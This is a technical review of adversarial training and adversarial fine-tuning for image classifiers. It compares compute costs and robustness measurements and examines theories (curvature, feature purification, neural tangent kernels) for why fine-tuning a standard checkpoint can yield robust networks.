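# Adversarial fine-tuning of standard checkpoints: how much compute it saves and how robust the result is

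## Adversarial training, its cost, and what starting from a trained network could save

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its output the same when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. At every training step, an attack algorithm modifies the examples to make the network err, and the network learns from the modified examples instead of the originals. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the method remains a leading defence. However, it requires a lot of compute, and Johnson and Rim (2026) argue in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that this is why adversarial attacks remain a problem even though an effective defence is known.

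Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. It starts with a network that has already gone through ordinary training and trains it on adversarial examples for a few more epochs (passes over the training data). Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, claimed that ten such epochs match or beat full adversarial training with an eighth to a tenth of the compute. Whether a figure like that means much depends on how one measures robustness and compute.

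A standard checkpoint contains the weights of a network trained only on unperturbed data. A robust checkpoint contains the weights of a network that has already had adversarial training. Adversarial training from scratch starts from random weights instead of a checkpoint.

### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adding a barely perceptible pattern to a picture could make an image classifier misclassify it. They computed the pattern by maximising the network's prediction error. The same pattern often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the picture too, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

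A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an arithmetic explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A single unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average magnitude m. Raising each input by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the total by ε·m·n. The increase therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with ε at 8/255 of the full brightness range, the combined effect equals that of switching about 96 inputs of average weight magnitude from black to white.

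Here ε is the perturbation size, the largest change the attacker may make to any one colour value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 permits a shift of up to eight steps. The perturbation size and the rule for measuring it make up the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do. The usual rule is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value, however many values change. In the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker also knows the network's weights.

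Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports both for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 87.25% and 45.84%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the resulting network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

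### The training objective and the attacks inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

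Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The formula is attractive as a goal because if the inner loss is small for every permitted δ, no permitted attack works.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practice relies on approximations built from gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

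$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were linear in the image, this step would be the best possible attack. In a real network it is a rough guess. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on the guess by taking several smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

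The operation Π clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. The attack usually starts at a random point within this range. PGD-K is the attack with K steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255.

One reason to trust PGD's approximation is that when Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that follow the same gradient, but it doesn't rule out that another kind of search would do better.

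For the outer problem, the method computes the weight gradient at the attacked image and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. Because each update changes which perturbations raise the loss most, the attack has to run again on every batch of images in every epoch. This accounts for almost all of the extra compute.

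### Why the test matters as much as the training

A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Any such figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its step size, which is fixed in advance, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. A poorly chosen step size stops the attack from making progress. When a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks to zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is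 enough to cause this. Doing so raises the measured robust accuracy without changing the network's decisions or making it more robust.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

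Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of the networks. It was comparatively small for plain adversarial training, with the network of Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. At the other extreme, one network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack is still the common benchmark. Johnson and Rim also built a PGD attack with thousands of iterations, but AutoAttack reliably beat it.

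Even the modest drops in accuracy matter when comparing training methods. If a fine-tuned network has 50% accuracy under PGD-20 and a network trained from scratch has 48% under AutoAttack, these figures don't show which is more robust.

### Two ways for robustness to disappear

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed it on four datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and ended at 48.6%. When they kept the best checkpoint instead of the last one, plain PGD training matched nearly all of the newer algorithms that had been reported to improve on it. A fair from-scratch baseline therefore needs early stopping, because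 otherwise a short fine-tuning run can win just by ending before robust overfitting lowers its accuracy.

Catastrophic overfitting is more abrupt and mostly affects training with a single-step attack. The network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still withstanding the attack it trains on. Wong, Rice and Kolter named it in *Fast is better than free* (2020), where a network trained with plain FGSM ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy against PGD. A random starting point and a slightly longer step raised the PGD accuracy to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255 the network lost its robustness again. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also found the random start insufficient at a perturbation size of 16/255, where it gave 22.24% robust accuracy, against 30.65% for training with PGD-10.

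The collapse often takes less than one epoch, according to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), and accuracy against FGSM can meanwhile rise above clean accuracy. Someone who tracks only accuracy against the training attack will therefore think training is going well.

### Counting the cost

Training a network on a batch of images takes a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. One unit of compute here is one forward and backward pass over the whole training set, which is what an ordinary epoch takes. Each step of PGD needs its own forward and backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the image, and the weight update needs one more. An epoch with K-step PGD (PGD-K) therefore takes about K+1 units, as Shafahi and colleagues state. FGSM is the case K=1, so an epoch with it takes two units.

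Measured times come out lower than this rule predicts:

- Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for PGD-7, a factor of 6.9 where the rule gives 8.
- Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained one network for 155 epochs each way on the same hardware. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours and PGD-10 took 14.7, a factor of 6.7 against a nominal 11.
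- Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robust checkpoint for 40 epochs in 2.26 hours without attacks and 13.50 hours with PGD-7, a factor of 6.0 against 8.

A likely reason is that an attack step can skip computing the gradients for the weights, which is a good part of the work in an ordinary backward pass. The rule is better used to count passes than to predict training time, which it somewhat overestimates.

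It can also be wrong in the other direction. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only the last layer of their network, the ordinary run took 0.71 hours and the adversarial run took 11.98, nearly 17 times as long. Updating one layer takes little compute, but the attack still has to compute gradients through the entire network, back to the image.

The compute for N epochs of adversarial training from scratch is (K+1)·N. For adversarial fine-tuning, it is C + (K+1)·F, where C is the number of clean epochs that produced the standard checkpoint and F is the number of fine-tuning epochs. If the checkpoint already exists for some other reason, the added compute is only (K+1)·F.

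With K=10, the numbers run as follows.

| Route | Cost in units | Saving against 200 epochs from scratch | Saving against 30 epochs from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 adversarial epochs from scratch | 2,200 | – | – |
| 30 adversarial epochs from scratch | 330 | 6.7-fold | – |
| 200 clean epochs, then 10 of fine-tuning | 310 | 7.1-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Downloaded checkpoint, then 10 of fine-tuning | 110 | 20-fold | 3-fold |

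The same ten epochs of fine-tuning save either a factor of 20 in compute or almost nothing, depending on two choices unrelated to the fine-tuning itself.

If the checkpoint's clean training isn't counted, the formula gives a saving of N/F, regardless of the number of attack steps, K. If it is counted and lasts as many epochs as adversarial training from scratch would, the saving can never exceed K+1, however short the fine-tuning, because the clean epochs still have to be run. This limit is 11 for PGD-10 and 2 for FGSM, so training one's own standard checkpoint and then fine-tuning it can save less when the attack uses fewer steps.

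The gain is even smaller when measured in hours. Using the factor of 6.7 that Gupta and colleagues measured, instead of 11, reduces the 7-fold saving in the table to 5-fold but leaves the 20-fold saving unchanged.

It is reasonable to set C to zero for someone who downloads a public ImageNet classifier, or who already runs an ordinary network and now wants a robust version, because that compute is spent either way. For someone who trains a standard checkpoint only to fine-tune it, C is part of the total. In an intermediate case, where five fine-tuning runs at different perturbation sizes share one checkpoint, each run carries a fifth of C, which makes 150 units per run in the example.

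### The baseline is a choice

The 30-epoch run in the table is a plausible baseline for judging fine-tuning. Wong and colleagues trained from scratch with PGD-7 and a learning rate that rises and then falls once over the run, and reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 epochs. That took 80 units of compute, less than half of what 200 clean epochs take. The original recipe of Mądry and colleagues used 205 epochs to reach about the same robust accuracy.

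The difference in training time is larger, 17.5 minutes against 4,966, but only part of it comes from running fewer epochs. That accounts for about a 20-fold reduction. The remaining factor of 14 comes from faster epochs, due to a smaller network and lower-precision arithmetic. Times from different papers often combine such effects, so it is better to compare the number of passes before comparing minutes.

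The same learning-rate schedule also shortens ordinary training to tens of epochs, so a fair comparison that shortens the baseline should shorten the clean run too. With 30 clean epochs and 10 of fine-tuning, the total is 140 units of compute against 330 for the baseline, a useful but modest 2.4-fold saving. This estimate assumes that a checkpoint from a short clean run is as good a starting point as one from a long run, which the calculation doesn't test.

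So a saving means something only at equal robustness, against a named baseline, and with the clean training either counted or openly declared free.

Equal robustness is the easiest of these conditions to get wrong. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, which cut training time about sevenfold, from 5,418 minutes to 785. Under PGD-20, the "free" network scored slightly higher than the network trained with PGD-7, 46.82% against 45.84%. But when Croce and Hein tested the released models with AutoAttack, a stronger test, the "free" network scored 41.47% and the PGD-7 network 44.04%, a gap of about two and a half points in the other direction.

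The baseline for measuring savings also changes among the most robust models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from a very large network and 500 million training samples. A smaller network with better-chosen settings reached 71.59%, beating the previous record by one percentage point with less than a third of the computation. A new method compared with that older record could therefore show a threefold saving just by copying the better settings, without using pretrained weights.

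## What adversarial fine-tuning changes inside a trained network

Ten or twenty epochs of adversarial training can be enough only if ordinary training has already learned most of what a robust network needs. A standard checkpoint has features that classify clean images well, but it has almost no robust accuracy. Some evidence suggests that these features need only a small correction, while other evidence suggests that standard and robust networks differ greatly.

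### A flatter loss around each image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared the same network before and after adversarial fine-tuning. They chose fine-tuning over training from scratch to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

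Robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 changed as follows.

| Attack | Standard checkpoint | After 20 epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

This perturbation size is half the usual 8/255, so 56.9% isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures for 8/255.

The gap between the attacks also shrank. PGD-20, which takes twenty gradient steps, lowered the standard checkpoint's accuracy by 38 points more than single-step FGSM did, but lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by only four points more. This would be expected if the loss had become almost linear around each image, since FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear loss.

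To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of colour values. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one direction. The researchers estimated these by comparing gradients a small, finite distance apart, because exact second derivatives describe the loss only very close to the image. The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply after fine-tuning. It also fell on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, after ten epochs.

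### How curvature helps an attacker

The same paper gives a bound that links curvature to the smallest successful perturbation. It treats the loss near an image x as a quadratic function and assumes two classes, with the network making an error once the loss reaches a threshold t. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the increase in loss that the attacker needs, g the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and u the corresponding direction. The length of the smallest successful perturbation r* then satisfies

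$$R(\|g\|)\le\|r^*\|\le R(|g^{\top}u|),\qquad\text{where}\quad R(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}$$

Here R(s) is the distance over which the loss rises by c along a direction with initial slope s and curvature ν.

The lower bound assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the steepest slope and the greatest curvature point the same way. A step of length α then raises the loss by ‖g‖α + να²/2, and setting this increase equal to c gives the formula. The upper bound comes from finding how far the attacker must go along one direction, u.

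Curvature makes the slope steeper as the perturbation grows, so the attacker can reach the loss threshold with a smaller perturbation. If the gradient has length 1 and the attacker needs to raise the loss by 1, the perturbation must have length at least 1 without curvature. This lower bound falls to 0.5 with ν = 4 and to 0.2 with ν = 40.

The two bounds on the smallest perturbation are closer together when the gradient is better aligned with the direction of greatest curvature. On a scale from 0 to 1, this alignment averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. At those averages, the upper bound is at most 2.3 times the lower one before fine-tuning and at most 1.1 times afterwards. The formula therefore nearly determines the smallest perturbation for the fine-tuned network, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. But it uses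 the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, so it applies only loosely to the ℓ∞ attacks in the table.

### Reducing curvature without adversarial training

Low curvature might cause robustness or merely accompany it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with CURE, a method that penalises curvature directly and never trains the network to classify adversarial examples. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

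$$\gamma\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$$

Here z is a unit vector in the FGSM direction, h is the distance over which the method compares gradients, and γ is the weight of the penalty. They trained standard checkpoints with this penalty for 20 epochs, raising h gradually over the first five.

At 8/255 under PGD-20, CURE raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training from scratch. A wider network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training from scratch. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD against the wider network, which makes it less likely that CURE merely hid the gradients from the attacker.

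In these tests, reducing curvature produces most of the robustness that adversarial training achieves. The remaining gap of four to seven points could come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses, or from poorly chosen settings, as the researchers suggest. A stronger penalty alone probably would not close the gap, because the CURE network's curvature was already very close to that of the adversarially fine-tuned one.

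### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer a theory of how adversarial training changes the weights, which the curvature of the loss doesn't show. They argue that clean training finds mostly the right features but mixes a small, fragile component into each, and that adversarial training mainly removes those components.

Their proof is for artificial data in which each input is x = Mz + ξ. The columns of M are d basic patterns, z records how much of each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Each input contains only about k patterns, where k is much smaller than d. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w*. The network has two layers of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is large enough, and gradient descent adjusts only the hidden weights.

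After clean training, many of the neurons have weights of roughly this form, where Θ hides constant factors:

$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,M_j+\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)w^{\star}_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a single pure pattern. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so it barely activates the mixture, but an attacker can add a little of every pattern. Per unit of length, such a perturbation changes the mixture's response about √d times as much as an ordinary input does, or about 55 times as much if d is 3,072.

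Each step of gradient descent moves the weights toward whatever correlates with the label on average. The weighted sum of all patterns does correlate with it, so the mixture builds up in the weights, and nothing in training on clean data removes it later. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that robust accuracy stays near zero even with unlimited training data, which rules out overfitting as the cause. The harmful direction is also the same for every network trained this way, which would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool one network with perturbations made for another.

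The theorem about adversarial training starts from the clean-trained network, so it applies to adversarial fine-tuning. After training with a single-step attack, the network classifies almost every input correctly under any perturbation within a given ℓ2 radius. The weights change by a fraction of their size that shrinks to zero as d grows. When k = d^0.36, the theorems use about d^1.01/η steps of clean training and d^0.72/η steps of adversarial training, where η is the learning rate. The adversarial phase is therefore shorter for large d, but these step counts can't be converted into epochs because they hide constants.

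Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights at different stages of training by cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. For most neurons, the similarity was around 0.2 or less between the random initial weights and the clean-trained weights, but around 0.8 or more between the clean-trained and adversarially trained weights.

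The conditions of the ResNet-34 measurement favoured small weight changes, though. The researchers froze the lower layers at already robust weights and trained only the layers above, first cleanly and then adversarially. They also stopped once accuracy matched that of the earlier robust network, because individual neurons could drift much further in a longer run. A standard checkpoint has fragile features in every layer, so its weights may have to change more.

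They also compared the two starting points for a whole ResNet-34. At 8/255, adversarial training reached 46.0% robust and 73.7% clean accuracy from clean-trained weights, and 45.7% and 71.6% from random weights. Under three other attacks, the robust accuracies also differed by at most half a point. Starting from clean-trained weights therefore doesn't seem to prevent adversarial training from reaching the same robustness, but the comparison doesn't show how few epochs would be enough.

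A later paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), gives less reason to expect a standard checkpoint to be a good starting point. It studies a two-layer convolutional network on data containing both robust and non-robust features. It proves that clean training learns mainly the non-robust features, and that adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. If real images resemble this data, a standard checkpoint has much more to relearn. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the data, so neither proof can settle how good a starting point a real checkpoint is.

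### Paths between standard and robust weights

Another approach is to look at what lies between standard and robust networks in the space of possible weights. Two separately trained networks can often be joined by a curve along which the loss stays low. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such a curve between a standard and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10:

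$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve's ends stay fixed at the two networks, w₁ and w₂, and training adjusts θ, which bends the curve between them. Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on clean images only. The clean loss had no barrier along the curve, but the loss under PGD-10 at 8/255 peaked between the two ends. This adversarial loss closely followed the largest curvature with respect to the input, the quantity in the bound above.

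The high adversarial loss along the curve may not be an obstacle to fine-tuning, which has to get from a standard network to a robust one, because the curve was not trained to keep that loss low. When Zhao and colleagues trained curves on adversarial examples instead, they found robust paths between two standard networks and between two robust ones.

The hill may also depend on the order of the neurons in each network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its output. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020), matching the neurons of two robust CIFAR-100 networks before joining them removed most of the barrier between them. Both of those networks were robust, so the result doesn't directly explain the hill between a standard network and a robust one.

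Fine-tuning can reduce the adversarial loss from the checkpoint until it reaches any nearby robust solution, so it doesn't have to reach one particular, separately trained robust network. A region of higher loss between the checkpoint and that network is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning.

### The kernel before and after the switch

The neural tangent kernel allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. For two images x and x′ it is

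$$k(x,x')=\nabla_{\theta}f(x)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta}f(x')$$

where f is the network's output. It measures how much a small weight update made for one image changes the output for another. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network is only fitting a linear classifier to fixed features, which researchers call lazy training. A changing kernel means that the features themselves are changing.

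*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tracked the neural tangent kernel of a ResNet-18 in three runs: 100 epochs of clean training, 100 epochs of adversarial training, and 50 clean epochs followed by 50 adversarial ones. The clean and adversarial runs settled on different kernels, each within about 30 epochs. In the mixed run, the kernel moved from the clean one towards the adversarial one after the switch, but this change was small compared with those at the start of training. The clean kernel therefore seems closer to the adversarial kernel than to the randomly initialised one, which is good evidence that fine-tuning needs to change the network less than training from scratch does.

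These runs used a perturbation size of 4/255. At 8/255 the two kernels were slightly further apart and the adversarial one took longer to settle, so larger perturbations may need more epochs of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may need to do more than keep a checkpoint's robust features and discard the rest. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this kind of selection on the kernels of idealised, infinitely wide networks. They found robust features, which tended to be the ones that training fits first, but keeping only these didn't give a classifier that was both accurate and robust. This is compatible with purification, which alters the features instead of selecting among them. In networks of ordinary size, they also found that the kernel changes more in adversarial than in clean training but settles much earlier.

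One result seems to show that robustness doesn't require new features. Loo and colleagues froze the kernel of a clean-trained network and adversarially trained a linear classifier on top of it, leaving out the checkpoint's own predictions. This reached 76.15% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 51.77% for ordinary adversarial training. But the researchers warn that PGD is unproven against linearised networks like these, and Croce and Hein's tests show how much a poorly suited attack can inflate robust accuracy. The figure would be convincing only if it held up against a stronger attack adapted to this method.

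The same method reached only 6.27% with the kernel of a randomly initialised network. This fits two theoretical results. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that such a kernel can't give meaningful robustness on their artificial data, and *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proved that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to an attack of a single gradient step. Features have to move away from their random start, and much of that movement may happen during clean training.

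In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked networks for 200 epochs and found that the kernel barely changed between epochs 10 and 100, then started changing again after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. How much fine-tuning changes the features may therefore depend on its learning-rate schedule as well as its length.

### A small correction, with a cost in clean accuracy

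Purification explains why robust accuracy can rise so quickly, why the kernel changes only slightly at the switch to adversarial training, and why clean-trained and random weights lead to similar results. It doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls. In the theorem, the fragile components hardly affect ordinary inputs, so removing them should barely change clean accuracy. But Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 fell from 93.9% clean accuracy to 73.7% when they trained it adversarially from clean-trained weights at 8/255.

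The loss of clean accuracy makes more sense if standard networks also rely on fragile features to classify ordinary images. Tsilivis and Kempe found many such features in their kernels, useful for prediction but easy to attack. A network that stops using them has less information for classifying some images, and a small correction to the weights can't avoid that. At 4/255, the same ResNet-34 kept 83.9% clean accuracy, ten points more than at 8/255. The idea of a small correction therefore fits better at 4/255, the perturbation size Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiment, than at the standard 8/255.

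## A ten-epoch recipe and its claims

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned standard checkpoints to study robustness, whereas Jeddi and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to replace adversarial training from scratch. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the usual 8/255, and on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On all three, they claimed better clean and robust accuracy than the best methods of the time, with an eighth to a tenth of the compute. Their tables bear out the claim about clean accuracy, but the claims about robustness and compute are harder to judge because most of the competing figures come from other papers, with different networks and hardware.

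### The recipe

The first step is ordinary training. For the two CIFAR datasets, Jeddi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on clean images for 200 epochs. For ImageNet, they downloaded a public ResNet-50.

The second step is ten epochs of training on PGD examples with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In a 2021 workshop version of the paper, Jeddi and colleagues give the learning rate in epoch e as

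$$\eta(e)=\begin{cases}0.0001\,e & \text{for } 1\le e\le 5\\[2pt] 0.0005/2^{\,e-5} & \text{for } 6\le e\le 10\end{cases}$$

The learning rate climbs from 0.0001 to 0.0005 over five epochs, then halves every epoch and ends near 0.000016. The paper calls this schedule "slow start, fast decay". The slow start should let the network learn adversarial examples without forgetting clean images, and the fast decay should leave it little time to overfit. The paper doesn't state how many attack steps were used in training, although the compute required depends directly on that number.

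### The argument against long plateaus

The fast decay comes from a theory about robust overfitting. Adversarial training requires the same label for every point within ε of a training image, so the boundary between classes has to bend around a small box instead of a single point. Learning such a boundary that generalizes to new images takes more data than ordinary classification. Jeddi and colleagues argue that a network that spends many epochs at one learning rate, a "plateau", has time to fit the box around each training image closely, which lowers its accuracy on test images.

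To test this, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned the same clean-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six separate runs, which differed only in whether the learning rate was halved every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

This fits the theory, but the runs differ in more than the length of their plateaus. If the rate starts at η₀ and halves every i epochs, the rates of all the epochs together add up to at most

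$$\eta_0\, i\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots\right)=2i\,\eta_0$$

With one-epoch plateaus, the learning rate summed over all epochs never exceeds 2η₀. After ten epochs the rate has fallen about a thousandfold, so training has practically stopped. With 100-epoch plateaus, the sum reaches 100η₀ before the first cut. The experiment therefore compares a little training with a lot, and early stopping would explain the outcome just as well.

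Other evidence points to early stopping. When training from scratch, Rice and colleagues got their best robust accuracy just after a long plateau in the learning rate, so the plateau had done no harm. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compared two learning-rate schedules for single-step training from scratch. A cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises and falls once, needed only a few epochs but often gave worse results than a piecewise schedule, which holds the rate constant for long stretches. Piecewise runs could beat cyclic ones even when they had to be stopped early because of catastrophic overfitting.

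The recipe can still work even if this explanation is wrong, because a schedule that shrinks the learning rate to almost nothing within ten epochs effectively stops training early.

### What the tables report

These are Jeddi and colleagues' main results, alongside the from-scratch training results they used for comparison. Models were tested at the perturbation size given for each dataset.

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
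|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| PGD from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| Fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| Fine-tuning, 500,000 extra images in clean training | 88.42% | 52.8% | 486 min |
| **CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| PGD from scratch, same network | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 min |
| "Free" training from scratch | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 min |
| Fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
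| Fine-tuning with ε = 10/255 | 66.57% | 25.12% | 486 min |
| **ImageNet, ε = 2/255** | | | |
| PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| "Free" training from scratch | 64.5% | 43.5% | 52 h |
| Single-step training from scratch | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 h |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |
| Fine-tuning, checkpoint from about a billion images | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 h |

Fine-tuning has the best clean accuracy on every dataset, but the basic recipe has the best robust accuracy only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it trails the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues by 2.6 points. On ImageNet it is two points behind PGD training and has the lowest robust accuracy of any adversarially trained network in the table.

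On ImageNet, the gap in robust accuracy between the fine-tuned network and the low-compute methods is small, and the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy is five to nearly nine points higher. Many users would therefore prefer it, but those results don't show that it is more robust. On CIFAR-100, training with perturbations of 10/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6, which shows how easily one can be traded for the other.

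The checkpoint in the last ImageNet row came from semi-supervised training on about a billion images, but the adversarial phase used only ImageNet and the same ten epochs. Clean accuracy was 5 points higher than with the ordinary checkpoint, and robust accuracy was 7.5 points higher. Adversarial training from scratch on a billion images would cost too much for most groups, so fine-tuning may be the only practical way to get this benefit. On CIFAR-10, however, half a million extra images in the clean phase added only 1.1 points of robust accuracy. Two comparisons are too few to establish how much a better checkpoint helps in general.

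### Where the baseline comes from

Jeddi and colleagues didn't train the CIFAR-10 baseline themselves. Its accuracies and training time match those reported by Shafahi and colleagues, who tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had released. That network, a WRN-32-10, took about four days to train on a Titan X graphics card. The fine-tuned network is slightly shallower, so architecture doesn't explain its lead.

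Early stopping might have changed the result, but the 205-epoch recipe of Mądry and colleagues doesn't include it. For a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) lists 47.04% without early stopping and 56.80% with it, about five points above the fine-tuned network's 51.7%. The 56.80% equals the peak that Rice and colleagues measured with a ten-step attack, so a twenty-step attack might narrow the gap somewhat. Even so, a baseline with early stopping would probably have beaten the fine-tuned network on CIFAR-10.

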